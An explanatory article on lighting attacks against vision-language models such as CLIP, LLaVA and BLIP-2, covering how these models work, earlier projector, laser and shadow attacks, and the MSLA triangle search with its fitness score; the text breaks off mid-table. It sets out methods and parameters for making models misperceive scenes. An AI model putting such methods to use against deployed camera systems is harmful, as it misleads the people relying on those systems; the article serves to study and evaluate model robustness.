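# Physical lighting attacks on vision-language models such as CLIP, LLaVA and BLIP

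## How do CLIP, LLaVA and BLIP connect images to words, and what makes an attack on them physical?

A physical lighting attack on a vision-language model is an attempt to make the model err by shining light onto the scene in front of its camera. The attacker needs no access to the camera or the computer behind it. Vision-language models (VLMs) relate images to text. Some score how well a picture and a phrase match, while others write text about a picture, such as a caption or the answer to a question. CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, is the standard example of a scoring model, while LLaVA and most of the BLIP family are known for writing text. In *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) present a method they call MSLA, in which they used a torch, a sheet of tinted plastic and a paper cutout to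 cast a coloured triangle onto everyday objects. They recorded cases in which several of these models then misdescribed the scene.

Such a small change can matter because of how these models turn a picture into numbers and how small the differences between those numbers are.

### CLIP and the softmax over labels

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, describes two separate neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a vector, or list of numbers. The two vectors have the same length, which makes it possible to compare a picture directly with a phrase. *Can Visual Encoder Learn to See Arrows?* (2025) gives that length as 512 for the smaller version, ViT-B/32, and 768 for the larger ViT-L/14. A ViT, or vision transformer, cuts the picture into square patches, and the last number in the name is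 the width of a patch in pixels.

CLIP compares the two vectors using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. During training, CLIP receives a batch of N images with their N captions and computes all N × N cosines, of which only N belong to true pairs. The training procedure, called contrastive learning, raises those N cosines and lowers the rest. After enough batches, an image's vector is closer to the vector of a correct description than to that of an incorrect one. A lighting attack tries to break this semantic alignment.

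CLIP can then sort pictures into categories that nobody trained it to sort, which researchers call zero-shot classification. The user writes down candidate labels, puts each into a phrase such as "a photo of a cup", and runs the phrases through the text encoder. The label whose vector has the highest cosine with the image vector wins. To turn the cosines c₁, c₂, … into probabilities, CLIP multiplies each by a scale factor and applies a softmax:

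p(label k) = exp(100 · cₖ) / [exp(100 · c₁) + exp(100 · c₂) + …]

OpenAI's *CLIP* documentation gives the factor as 100. In the original paper, the model learns the factor during training, up to a limit of 100.

That factor does a great deal of work. Take an invented picture of a cup and three candidate labels, and suppose that an attack lowers only the cosine for "cup":

| Cosine for "cup" | Cup | Bowl (cosine 0.24) | Vase (cosine 0.22) |
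|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28, original picture | 98% | 2% | under 1% |
| 0.26, weak attack | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 0.23, stronger attack | 24% | 67% | 9% |

A drop of 0.05 takes CLIP from near-certainty about the right label to fair confidence in a wrong one. The angle between the image vector and the vector for "cup" has grown from about 74 degrees to about 77. Without the factor of 100, the three labels would have scored roughly 34, 33 and 32 per cent for the original picture, so the same label would have won, but only narrowly.

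The margins in the example are realistic. In OpenAI's sample output for one small photograph, "snake" gets 65.31 per cent and "turtle" 12.29 per cent, but working backwards through the softmax gives a difference of only about 0.017 between their cosines.

The success rate of an attack on zero-shot classification also depends on the list of labels. If the choice were between "cup" and a label with a cosine of 0.15, the same drop to 0.23 would leave the answer unchanged.

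### LLaVA: image features as extra words

CLIP can only rank phrases it is given. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, the Large Language and Vision Assistant, which generates free text about an image. It joins CLIP's ViT-L/14 image encoder to Vicuna, an open language model.

LLaVA uses CLIP's image encoder but not its text encoder. It takes the image encoder's grid features, which are one vector per patch, instead of the single vector that summarizes the picture. It multiplies each grid feature by a learned matrix W to produce a "visual token" of the same length as the vectors that its language model, Vicuna, uses for words. Vicuna can then process the visual tokens alongside the words of the question, and it generates its answer from both, one token at a time.

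Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. They first adjusted W alone on 595,000 captioned images, then adjusted W and Vicuna together on 158,000 examples of instructions and responses. A text-only GPT model had written those examples from captions and object positions. The image encoder's weights did not change in either stage, so LLaVA's entire visual input comes through a network that anyone can download.

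LLaVA-1.5, which appears in the MSLA tests, keeps this design. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network and moved to a version of CLIP that accepts 336 × 336 pixel images. With patches 14 pixels wide, that makes 24 × 24 = 576 visual tokens. A spot of light that covers a twentieth of the image directly affects about 29 of them. It can also change the others, because each transformer layer mixes information between patches.

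The calculation in the cup example doesn't apply directly to LLaVA, which computes no cosines and has no fixed list of answers. But LLaVA still depends on its encoder. If the features describe a vase, the only other input that could counter them is the wording of the question given to Vicuna. In reviewing earlier work, Zhao and colleagues similarly note that models of this type are more sensitive to changes in the image when the text gives them little context.

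### Three models with the name BLIP

The original *BLIP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) was not built on CLIP. Its image encoder started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and its text network started from BERT, an older language model. The text network has three modes. It can encode a sentence separately from the image, with a contrastive objective much like CLIP's, predict whether a sentence and an image belong together, or write a caption. In the last two modes, extra layers inside the text network, called cross-attention, let every word position use information from the image patches. In LLaVA, the picture enters only once, at the start, as part of the prompt.

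BLIP-2 is closer in design to LLaVA than to the original BLIP. *BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) connects a frozen image encoder, either CLIP's ViT-L/14 or a larger model from the EVA-CLIP project, to a frozen language model by training a module between them called the Querying Transformer, or Q-Former. The Q-Former has 32 learned vectors, called queries, which gather information from the image features through cross-attention. ViT-L/14 produces 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, and the Q-Former outputs 32 vectors of 768 numbers each, less than a tenth as many numbers in total. Another layer converts these vectors to the size the language model needs, and they are placed before the prompt.

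There is no strong reason to expect such a narrow channel to filter out a stray patch of light. The training objectives reward the queries for keeping whatever in the features is most relevant to text, and if the encoder's features for a pink triangle resemble those for an umbrella, that resemblance is relevant to text.

*InstructBLIP* (2023) changed this design by also giving the Q-Former the user's instruction, so the question influences which features the queries extract. This matters for attacks because the same lit scene can reach the language model in a different form depending on what the user asks.

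Zhao and colleagues claim in their abstract that MSLA causes severe errors in "LLaVA and BLIP", but their tables report results for BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, not the original BLIP. The BLIP-type models they tested all use an encoder from the CLIP family, so an image made to fool CLIP could plausibly fool them too. The original BLIP, from 2022, has no such encoder, so these results don't show whether the attack would work on it. BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP also rely on a Q-Former, a component that later models in the BLIP, Qwen-VL and InternVL series have largely dropped, according to *LLaVA Steering* (2024).

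### What counts as an attack, and what the attacker knows

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model errs on it, although a person would still recognise the content. Most research on VLMs has used noise too faint to notice, with a mathematical limit on how much pixel values may change. In *Light as Deception*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that denoising software can often remove such noise. They also adopt an argument from earlier work that changes need not be invisible in practice, because people who look at a picture seldom have the original beside it. A visible change can therefore go unnoticed as an attack if it looks ordinary, and unusual lighting is a natural way to make one. But no formula defines what looks ordinary. Yang and colleagues' definition requires that people see the same content in both pictures, a condition that an optimiser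 cannot compute.

A physical attack changes the scene before the camera captures it, whereas a digital attack edits the image file. Simulated light is digital, however realistic it looks, because a program that paints a glowing triangle onto a photograph or relights the whole image is changing the pixels directly. Much of the published work on lighting and VLMs is digital, and all the accuracy figures in the MSLA tables come from digital tests.

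Attacks can also be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack succeeds with any error. In the cup example, pushing "cup" below 0.24 is enough, whichever label replaces it. A targeted attack must produce a particular error, such as "vase", which is harder because the attacker has to raise that label from third place to first. For a caption or an answer, the attacker would have to make the model produce a specific false statement. MSLA is untargeted, so the attacker can cause an error but can't choose what the model outputs instead.

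How an attacker searches for an effective attack depends on what they know about the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which give the direction of change for each pixel that hurts the correct answer most. The relighting attack by Yang and colleagues uses gradients. A score-based black-box attacker doesn't have the weights but can see the output probabilities. For example, the weak attack in the table lowered the probability of "cup" from 98 to 87 per cent without changing the label. An attacker who sees the probabilities can tell that this attempt helped and try a variation on it, but would learn nothing from the winning label alone. MSLA searches this way, and also requires the correct label and the full list of candidates.

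Many deployed systems do not reveal their weights or probabilities. In a transfer attack, the attacker instead prepares the image on a model they control, then shows it to the target in the hope that both models make the same mistake. Public encoders such as CLIP make this preparation easier. Only testing on the target can show whether the mistake transfers, because the success rate on the first model does not predict the rate on the second.

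### What real light has to survive

A digital attack gives the model exactly the pixels the attacker chose. In a physical lighting attack, the surface absorbs part of the light, the camera records some of the rest, and the camera's software adjusts brightness and colour before the model receives the image. Red light barely shows on a deep blue mug, for example, because the mug reflects little red. A lamp can also only add light, whereas a digital edit can darken a pixel or replace its colour.

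Light from other sources weakens the effect of the attacker's light. A torch that adds 300 lux (the unit of light falling on a surface) doubles the illumination of a table in a room lit to 300 lux. On a street under an overcast sky, at perhaps 10,000 lux, the same torch adds 3 per cent. The camera's exposure also matters. If the camera lowers its exposure in response to the bright patch, the whole frame darkens, including the parts the attacker meant to leave alone. If it does not, the patch may overload the sensor and come out white, losing the colour the attacker chose.

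Distance, angle and surface shape also make the attack harder. An ordinary spreading beam is twice as wide and a quarter as bright at two metres as at one. When the camera moves back, the object and the patch take up fewer pixels, and the model's rescaling to 224 or 336 pixels blurs them further. A slanted beam stretches the pattern, and a curved surface bends it.

Camera noise does the least damage to any single picture, but it changes from frame to frame. In the stronger attack on the cup, the cosine similarity for "bowl" is only 0.01 higher than for the correct label. A slightly larger fluctuation restores the correct answer, so an attack that barely succeeds on a still image may work in some video frames and fail in others. A robust physical attack needs a larger margin. One way to get it is to search for a pattern that works on average over many simulated distances, angles and exposures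 instead of on one photograph.

Zhao and colleagues recorded how their plastic sheet looked through the target camera and started the search from that colour, whereas the digital version starts from random values. This corrects much of the mismatch between screen colours and real ones for that camera, but a camera with a different white balance would need a new measurement.

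## How was light used against vision systems before?

Researchers had been fooling image classifiers with light for several years before they tried it on VLMs. An image classifier picks one label from a list fixed during training and has no text encoder. The early attacks remain useful for judging the later ones because researchers carried them out with real projectors, lasers and pieces of cardboard in front of real cameras. ITA and LightD, two later relighting attacks on VLMs, exist only as edited image files.

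### What light can do to a pixel

The light that reaches a camera from a point on an object is roughly the light falling on that point multiplied by its reflectance, the fraction of each colour that the surface sends back:

recorded light = reflectance × (light already there + light the attacker adds)

Suppose a lamp adds 50 units of red light and 50 of green. A white card that reflects 90 per cent of both sends back 45 units of each, and the camera records a yellow patch. A red jumper that reflects 80 per cent of the red and 10 per cent of the green sends back 40 and 5, so it only looks a brighter red. A shadow instead removes some of the light already there, as when someone holds cardboard between the sun and the object.

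Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021), in *Optical Adversarial Attack*, wrote a fuller version of this relation for a projector:

g = V · M(f) + b

Here f is the colour the computer sends to the projector for one pixel, as three numbers between 0 and 1 for red, green and blue. M is the projector's response curve, which is needed because doubling a number does not double the light. V is a 3 × 3 matrix that gives how much each projected colour contributes to each colour the camera records, so it includes the reflectance of the surface. The last term, b, is what the camera would record from the background light alone. Both V and b change from one point of the scene to the next.

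Since f must stay between 0 and 1, the camera can record only a limited set of colours at each point. That set is large on rough fabric but small on a bright red shirt, where the red channel is already close to the camera's maximum. A shiny apple is also difficult because it reflects the light like a mirror. If the colours that would fool the classifier lie outside the set, a better search algorithm won't help.

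### Projectors: OPAD and SPAA

Gnanasambandam and colleagues built an attack called OPAD on this formula. Because a projector can only add light, OPAD first covers the object in even grey light, at a level of 140 out of 255 in one outdoor test. The attack pattern can then raise or lower the light from that level, making parts of the object brighter or darker. Six calibration photographs are enough to estimate V, M and b. The attacker then computes a pattern from the classifier's gradients and, after each step, moves any colour the projector can't produce back into its range.

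Outdoors, OPAD made a classifier label a real metal stop sign as a 30 speed limit. A more informative test used four objects indoors. Gnanasambandam and colleagues tried 16 targeted attacks on each object, one for every combination of four wrong labels, two classifiers and two ways of limiting the change to the image. Of the 64 attacks, 31 (48 per cent) succeeded. All 16 worked on a cardigan, 8 on a basketball, 4 on a mug and 3 on a teddy bear. The object's material mattered far more than the choice of classifier, as the two classifiers differed by only three successes in 32 attempts each.

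Calibration also affected the success rate. In a separate test on a book with 15 wrong labels, OPAD succeeded for ten of them, while an older projector method that applied one colour correction to the whole scene succeeded for three. A pattern that OPAD had found for the stop sign still worked after a 30-degree change in the camera's position and several changes of ISO, the camera's sensitivity setting. It failed when the camera zoomed out a long way and at the highest ISO, where many pixels reached their maximum value.

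Light attacks leave less evidence behind than stickers, but they can still be noticeable while in progress. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), a survey, considers them stealthier than stickers because the attacker never has to alter the object. Gnanasambandam and colleagues, however, concluded that they could not make OPAD unnoticeable, since the pattern must be strong enough to survive the losses in the projector, the surface and the lens.

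Huang and Ling (2020), in *SPAA*, had tried harder to keep the pattern faint. Instead of a formula, they used a neural network to predict how a projected picture would look when photographed. They trained it for each scene by projecting 500 sample pictures and photographing the results. Gradients can pass through such a network, so the search could work backwards from the classifier's output to the projector's pixels. At each step, the search strengthened the attack if the probability of the wrong label was under 0.9 or the change to the image was below a set size. Otherwise, it made the change less visible.

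Huang and Ling's most useful comparison is with a two-stage attacker, who first computes a digital attack on the photograph and then works out what to project to reproduce it. They ran both methods on 13 real scenes, and the figures below are for patterns of similar strength after projection.

| Classifier | Targeted, SPAA | Targeted, two-stage | Untargeted, SPAA | Untargeted, two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
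| Inception v3 | 68% | 20% | 100% | 85% |
| ResNet-18 | 92% | 41% | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-16 | 83% | 34% | 100% | 100% |

In one scene, part of the pattern computed in the digital stage fell in the shadow of a bucket, where the projector's beam could not reach. Ignoring the optics therefore reduced targeted successes by more than half but barely affected untargeted ones. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model makes any error, so it can tolerate a less precise projection.

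Huang and Ling also tested an older gradient-free search that places one coloured square on the scene. It caused an untargeted error in one to three of the 13 scenes, depending on the classifier, and never produced the chosen label. The square could lower confidence in the correct label, but they thought it was too simple to raise confidence in a particular wrong one.

SPAA has high success rates but requires a lot of preparation. Its network learns one arrangement of projector, camera and object, and the attacker needs pictures from the target's viewpoint. Huang and Ling also list sensitivity to the surrounding light as a limitation.

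### Lasers, shadows and reflected light

A laser is much easier to carry than a calibrated projector. In *Adversarial Laser Beam*, Duan, Mao and colleagues (2021) searched over the physical settings of a laser beam rather than an image's pixels, and fooled classifiers in both digital and physical tests. Gnanasambandam and colleagues object that the attack is untargeted and that nothing limits the beam's brightness. Passers-by are also likely to notice a bright beam across an object.

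Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) responded to that conspicuousness in *Shadows can be Dangerous* by attacking traffic-sign classifiers with shadows, which people see on road signs every day. To simulate a shadow, they converted the image to LAB, a format with one channel for lightness and two for colour, and multiplied the lightness inside a triangle by a factor k. They took a typical value for k from 400 photographs of real shadows, in which the shaded areas had on average 43 per cent of the lightness of the unshaded ones and almost the same colour.

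Only the positions of the triangle's three corners were left to choose. Zhong and colleagues chose them using particle swarm optimisation, which moves a group of candidate triangles around the image. Each candidate moves partly towards the best position it has found and partly towards the best position any candidate has found. The best position is the one that gives the lowest confidence in the correct sign, so this is a score-based black-box attack. It took an average of 91 queries to fool a classifier of US signs and 127 to fool one of German signs.

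With k at 0.43, the digital attack succeeded on 98.23 per cent of the US test images and 90.47 per cent of the German ones, after the researchers removed signs that were already dark. With a fainter shadow (k at 0.70), the rates fell to 73 and 67 per cent. Nine-sided shapes did better than triangles, at 99.6 and 97.6 per cent, but they look less natural and are harder to cut out of cardboard.

For the physical version, the researchers searched for a triangle that worked on average over the original image and ten copies with random changes in resolution, brightness, viewing angle, blur and k. A second search then pushed the classifier towards the same wrong answer every time. Outdoors, they used a piece of cardboard to cast the shadow onto a 25 mph speed-limit sign and moved a camera towards it. The attack succeeded in all 220 frames, and in 95.91 per cent of them the classifier classified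 the sign as a 35 mph limit. In a dark stairwell, with a torch as the light source, the success rates for four signs were 95 to 100 per cent over 100 frames each.

These are the strongest physical figures in this line of work, but they should be read with some caution because they come from only five videos. In the outdoor test, the researchers drew a box around the sign by hand in each frame, so no software had to find it first. The classifiers were small networks that classified only traffic signs. The attack also needs one strong light source, because when several lamps light the object, each brightens the shadows created by the others.

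A shadow cast by the sun moves during the day. In a simulation with eight German speed-limit signs, Zhong and colleagues placed a virtual piece of cardboard so that its shadow would fool the classifier at 8.30 in the morning and be harmless before and after. The errors lasted from tens of seconds to several minutes. An attacker could in principle fix the cardboard in place and be elsewhere when the error happens, as long as the sun is shining at that time.

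MSLA and the shadow attack both use a triangle, rely on scores and count any error as a success, but MSLA's equipment derives from RFLA, a reflected-light attack that Wang and colleagues published in 2023. In RFLA, the attacker places a tinted plastic sheet and a paper cutout in front of a mirror, which reflects a coloured shape onto the object. Wang and colleagues reported that it worked with both sunlight and a torch. Unlike a shadow, the reflection lets the attacker choose a colour and use the sun's brightness.

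Laser and projector attacks had worked poorly in bright surroundings because daylight overpowers their light. In 2024, Hsiao and colleagues proposed a natural light attack on traffic signs. *When Lighting Deceives* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) reports that this attack keeps working under stronger surrounding light.

Liu, Ruan and colleagues then tested the shadow attack and the natural light attack on four versions of CLIP, applying them digitally to 300 photographs of everyday things from COCO, a large public image collection. The natural light attack lowered zero-shot accuracy by at most three percentage points, and had no effect on OpenAI's CLIP. The shadow attack lowered it by 3 to 16 points. Both effects are far smaller than the success rates above 90 per cent that shadows achieved on road signs. The pictures and labels changed along with the models, so the comparison isn't exact,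 but success against a small sign classifier is clearly a poor guide to success against CLIP.

### ITA: several simulated lamps and an evolutionary search

Liu, Ruan and colleagues thought that a single patch of light or shade was too limited, and often too obviously artificial, to test a VLM properly. Their Illumination Transformation Attack relights the whole photograph. It describes the lighting as a few soft spots, each with a centre (x, y), an intensity I and a radius r. At any point z of the image, the total light is

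F(z) = Σᵢ Iᵢ · exp(−‖z − (xᵢ, yᵢ)‖² / 2rᵢ²)

Each term is a Gaussian, or bell curve. A spot's brightness falls to 61 per cent of its peak at a distance r from its centre, and to 14 per cent at 2r. The main experiments used three spots with intensities from 0.5 to 1.0 and radii from 10 to 50, so twelve numbers describe the entire lighting, none of them a colour or a depth. Although the spots are called point light sources, they have positions only in the picture, not in the room.

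A program called IC-Light uses this map of brightness to relight the original photograph. IC-Light is a diffusion model, a type of image generator that starts from noise and removes it step by step. Yang and colleagues explain in the LightD paper that IC-Light's training builds in the fact that a scene's appearance under two lamps together is the sum of its appearances under each lamp alone. This encourages plausible results, but IC-Light is not a physical simulation, because it still has to estimate the shape and material of everything in the picture.

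The search for harmful lighting balances three quantities:

- The adversarial term is −log p, where p is CLIP's probability for the correct label. It grows as CLIP loses confidence in that label.
- The perceptual term, LPIPS, measures how far the relit picture has moved from the original in the internal features of another neural network. A smaller value is supposed to mean that the two look more alike to a person. Its weight is 0.1.
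- The distance term is a penalty on any two lights that are less than 50 units apart, which stops them from merging into one. Its weight is 0.01.

The published formula adds the three terms together, and the supplement to *When Lighting Deceives* describes the search as maximising the sum. Taken literally, that would reward distorting the picture and bunching the lights together, which the second and third terms are meant to prevent. Maximising the adversarial term minus the other two would fit the stated aims. The formula for p also omits CLIP's scale factor of 100. Without the factor, a drop of 0.05 in the correct label's cosine changes the adversarial term by about 0.05. With it, the same drop in the cup example changes the term by about 1.4. Including the factor or leaving it out therefore affects how much weight the search gives to a natural appearance. Anyone reproducing ITA would need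 to settle both points first.

To find the lights, ITA uses CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), a search method that needs no gradients. It keeps a probability distribution over the twelve numbers and repeats three steps:

1. Draw 20 sets of lights from the distribution.
2. Relight the photograph with each set and calculate the score.
3. Move the centre of the distribution towards the best sets, and stretch or shrink its spread in the directions that have been paying off.

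With 200 repetitions, the search produces up to 4,000 relit versions of one photograph, though it can stop early if it no longer improves. According to the supplement, this takes about 40 minutes of GPU time per photograph, which is practical for testing a model but far too slow for an attacker who has to react to a changing scene. In a separate test of the settings, two lights succeeded more often than the three used in the main experiments, so a more complicated set-up does not necessarily make a stronger attack.

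The search cut the accuracy of one public CLIP model from 97 to 46 per cent, and the resulting images also lowered the captioning and question-answering scores of LLaVA and BLIP-2. ITA is entirely digital, but twelve numbers are few enough that someone with three dimmable lamps could attempt a rough imitation.

### LightD: a suggestion from GPT, then gradients

LightD, by Yang and colleagues, also uses IC-Light but gives the attacker much more freedom. IC-Light receives the photograph and a reference lighting image, a plain picture that fades from one colour to another in a certain direction, and relights the photograph to match. Yang and colleagues chose plain colour fades because IC-Light's standard modes, which take a written description or a background picture, tend to alter the scene's background as well as its lighting.

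GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, first looks at the photograph and picks a starting colour, an end colour and a direction from fixed lists. Yang and colleagues present this as a way to keep the lighting natural, but in the prompt in their appendix they ask for a combination that will "effectively obscure the details in the image" and recommend dark colours such as black. The attack on BLIP-2 was almost as strong when they started from random colours instead, with a caption score of 0.829 compared with 0.811 for GPT-4o's choices (a lower score means a stronger attack).

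LightD then optimises the lighting in two rounds, both using gradients from the model under attack. The first round adjusts the two colours and the balance between them. The second no longer requires a smooth fade and adjusts the reference lighting image pixel by pixel. At each step of the second round, LightD makes five copies of the lighting image at different sizes, relights the photograph with each, and adds up the gradients so that the result doesn't depend on one resolution. Both rounds increase the attacked model's error on the correct text. Another term in the objective is meant to keep the relit picture close to the original, as measured by the image encoder of a small CLIP model.

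The gradients have to pass through IC-Light to reach the lighting. Liu, Ruan and colleagues had used an evolutionary search because they regarded IC-Light as non-differentiable. LightD is more efficient, but only a white-box attacker can use it.

Yang and colleagues tested the captioning models BLIP, BLIP-2 and CLIPCap on 1,000 photographs from each of three collections. CLIPCap is a small model that writes captions from CLIP's image vector. The researchers scored the captions with CIDEr, which compares each caption with several that people wrote for the same picture and gives more credit for matching unusual phrases. A higher score means a closer match.

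| Model | COCO, original → relit | Flickr30K, original → relit | Flickr8K, original → relit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPCap | 1.094 → 0.211 | 0.433 → 0.086 | 0.545 → 0.088 |
| BLIP | 1.355 → 0.502 | 0.674 → 0.190 | 0.844 → 0.193 |
| BLIP-2 | 1.330 → 0.811 | 0.745 → 0.417 | 0.924 → 0.503 |

CLIPCap lost at least 80 per cent of its CIDEr score on every collection, BLIP between 63 and 77 per cent, and BLIP-2 between 39 and 46 per cent. Relighting can therefore disrupt the original BLIP too, at least digitally and with full access to its weights. These figures do not show how often the models hallucinated, because CIDEr measures similarity to human captions, and a caption can score lower for leaving out a dog as well as for inventing a cat.

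The same pattern appears in visual question answering. On COCO, BLIP's accuracy fell from 86.54 to 58.26 per cent and BLIP-2's from 56.75 to 40.31. On DAQUAR, a question set on which both models already do badly, BLIP fell from 24.21 to 11.68 per cent and BLIP-2 from 15.85 to 8.52.

Yang and colleagues compared LightD with six earlier attacks that alter the colours or brightness of an image file. LightD usually did the most damage, though sometimes by a very small margin. EdgeFool, which exaggerates fine detail, reduced BLIP's accuracy on COCO questions to 58.54 per cent, almost the same as LightD, and lowered CLIPCap's CIDEr score on COCO slightly more than LightD did. SemanticAdv, a colour attack, harmed BLIP-2 more than LightD did on DAQUAR.

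The case for LightD therefore rests partly on how natural its pictures look, and the evidence for that is mixed. The comparison uses NIQE, an automatic estimate of image quality in which lower is better. The relit pictures scored better than the unedited photographs in the CLIPCap test on COCO (8.65 versus 9.53), but worse in the BLIP test on COCO captions (9.78 versus 5.79). It's hard to tell from these scores whether a person would find the lighting ordinary.

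### Why a lamp cannot easily copy the lighting image

Yang and colleagues ran each of the two rounds of LightD's optimisation alone against BLIP-2 on COCO captions, then both together. Two further caption scores are BLEU, which is based on shared word sequences, and SPICE, which is based on shared objects and relations.

| What the attack optimises | CIDEr | BLEU | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original photographs) | 1.330 | 0.757 | 0.225 |
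| Lighting parameters alone | 1.136 | 0.692 | 0.195 |
| Reference lighting image alone | 0.868 | 0.612 | 0.160 |
| Both | 0.811 | 0.605 | 0.156 |

In LightD, adjusting the colours and their balance lowers CIDEr by 0.194, or 15 per cent. Adjusting the lighting image alone lowers it by 0.462, which is 89 per cent of the drop from adjusting both. Nearly all of LightD's strength therefore comes from editing the lighting image pixel by pixel, which is the hardest part to reproduce in a room.

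A pair of tinted lamps could approximate a fade between two colours. A freely edited lighting image would need a projector, because at a resolution of 512 × 512, for example, it contains 786,432 values. The lighting image is also aligned with the camera's view, while a projector stands somewhere else. A pattern meant for a cup may therefore land partly on the wall behind it, and the objects cast shadows that the lighting image does not contain. Moving the camera also breaks the alignment.

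Even a perfectly aligned projector can only add to the light already in the room. IC-Light can repaint the scene without its original lighting, and black areas in the lighting image can darken whatever they cover. A projector cannot do this unless its own light already provides much of the illumination, as in OPAD. Saturated and shiny surfaces limit it further.

The lighting image is an input to IC-Light, a neural network, and gradient steps change it to do the most harm, whether or not the result resembles light. Some of the resulting patterns may work because of quirks in how IC-Light turns a lighting image into pixels, which real surfaces do not share. Yang and colleagues did not test any of their lighting in front of a camera, so it is unknown how much of the effect depends on IC-Light.

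The closest physical evidence comes from Huang and Ling's two-stage attacks, which also began with a digital picture and then tried to reproduce it with a projector. Most of the untargeted attacks that worked digitally still worked when projected, so a physical copy of LightD's lighting might also cause some errors. But Huang and Ling used a calibrated projector, a still scene and a camera they controlled. For ordinary lamps, the 15 per cent drop from the lighting parameters is more relevant, though it assumes that a real room would respond to the lamps as IC-Light predicts.

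## How does the triangular light attack choose its pattern?

MSLA adjusts nine values that describe a single triangle of coloured light, whereas LightD can adjust hundreds of thousands of values in its lighting image. For each photograph, a program paints many triangles onto copies of the image and runs CLIP on every copy. It then builds new triangles from the ones that most lowered CLIP's confidence in the correct label.

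### Nine numbers for one triangle

Zhao and colleagues write each candidate triangle as a list:

Θ = (x_rel, y_rel, r, R, G, B, φ₁, φ₂, φ₃)

The triangle's corners lie on an invisible circle. The first two numbers fix the circle's centre, r is its radius in pixels, and the three angles set where the corners fall on it. R, G and B give the triangle's colour, each on a scale from 0 to 255.

The circle's radius ranges from 10 pixels to a fraction γ of the image's shorter side, with γ set to 0.2 in the main experiments. With a much smaller radius, rounding could move all three corners of the triangle onto the same pixel.

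The relative coordinates x_rel and y_rel run from 0 to 1. In an image W pixels wide and H pixels high, the centre is at

x = r + x_rel · (W − 2r)

y = r + y_rel · (H − 2r)

which keeps the whole circle inside the picture. Each corner is then at

xᵢ = x + r · sin φᵢ

yᵢ = y + r · cos φᵢ

Take a 640 × 480 image, a radius of 80, relative coordinates of 0.5 and 0.25, and angles of 0, 120 and 240 degrees. The centre is at x = 80 + 0.5 × 480 = 320 and y = 80 + 0.25 × 320 = 160. The corners are:

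| Angle | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 320 + 80 × 0 = 320 | 160 + 80 × 1 = 240 |
| 120° | 320 + 80 × 0.866 ≈ 389 | 160 − 80 × 0.5 = 120 |
| 240° | 320 − 80 × 0.866 ≈ 251 | 160 − 80 × 0.5 = 120 |

Image software usually counts y from the top, so this triangle points downwards. It covers about 8,300 pixels, or 2.7 per cent of the picture.

Evenly spaced angles give the largest triangle that fits in a circle, with an area of about 1.3r². In a square image with side S, the largest allowed radius is 0.2S, so the triangle covers at most about 5.2 per cent of the image. Most candidates are smaller. Three random angles give an average area of about 0.48r², which is under 2 per cent of the image even at the largest radius.

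Zhao and colleagues chose the circle because they thought three freely moving corners would need complicated rules to guarantee a valid triangle. That seems overstated, since three random points almost always form a triangle, and the shadow attack searched over free corners without trouble. Free corners would also take six numbers, the same as a centre, a radius and three angles. The circle's practical advantage is that one number, the radius, limits the triangle's size. It still allows slivers whenever the three angles are close together, but a sliver changes so few pixels that the search is unlikely to keep it.

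The circle comes from *RFLA*, the reflected-light attack by Wang, Yao and colleagues (2023). They used two angles and placed the third corner directly opposite the first, so one side of the triangle was always a diameter of the circle and the triangle always had a right angle. MSLA's third angle allows a triangle of any shape, but its size limit is much stricter. RFLA's radius could reach half of the image's shorter side, so its triangle could cover up to a quarter of a square image.

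### Mixing the colour into the photograph

Two other settings, which the search does not change, affect how the program paints the triangle. A mask marks the pixels that the attack may alter. The transparency α controls how strongly the colour covers them, and despite its name, a higher value makes the triangle more opaque. Zhao and colleagues set α to 0.5 but do not publish their formula for mixing the colours. In RFLA, a value of 1 replaces the pixel with the pure colour. The standard formula that behaves this way is

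new pixel = (1 − α) · old pixel + α · triangle colour

Suppose a pure blue triangle (0, 0, 255) falls on a light grey wall (200, 200, 200). With α at 0.5, the wall becomes (100, 100, 228). A blue lamp could raise the blue value, but it could not halve the red and green values. If MSLA uses this formula, its digital triangle behaves more like tinted film laid over the photograph than like light, and it also halves the contrast of the image underneath.

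The digital search can even choose black. *Adversarial Catoptric Light* (Hu and Shi, 2022) describes an earlier attack on image classifiers that also searched for coloured polygons of light. Hu and Shi specified colours such as white and yellow for their physical tests because a lamp cannot produce black light. Wang and colleagues likewise held the colour fixed during the search for their physical attacks. MSLA's physical version only starts from the measured colour of the plastic sheet, so if the search then changes R, G and B, the final colour may no longer match the sheet.

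The mask also matters because it limits which parts of the picture the attack can change. Wang and colleagues used it to keep the shape on the stop signs they attacked, but Zhao and colleagues do not specify the mask for their COCO photographs. If it allowed changes everywhere, a triangle covering 5 per cent of the picture could tint the whole of a small object. CLIP might then fail because the object is harder to see rather than because the triangle resembles something else.

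### The score that the search tries to lower

The search gives each triangle a score, or fitness, and tries to make it as low as possible:

L = log(p_true + ε) − H

Here p_true is the probability CLIP gives to the correct label after the program has painted the triangle. The logarithm falls steeply as this probability approaches zero. A drop in probability from 2 to 1 per cent lowers the logarithm by 0.69, as much as a drop from 98 to 49 per cent. The constant ε, which Zhao and colleagues set to e⁻¹⁰ or about 0.000045, stops the logarithm from falling below −10.

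H is the Shannon entropy of the probabilities for all the labels, −Σ p log p, and measures how evenly CLIP spreads its confidence. It is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when every label has the same share. With the 80 COCO labels that Zhao and colleagues used, the maximum is log 80, or about 4.4. Because the formula subtracts H, a triangle that spreads CLIP's confidence across more labels gets a lower score.

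Three invented results for a picture of a cup show how the two terms combine. In each row, the labels not mentioned share the remaining probability equally.

| CLIP's output | log(p_true + ε) | Entropy H | Score L |
|---|---|---|---|
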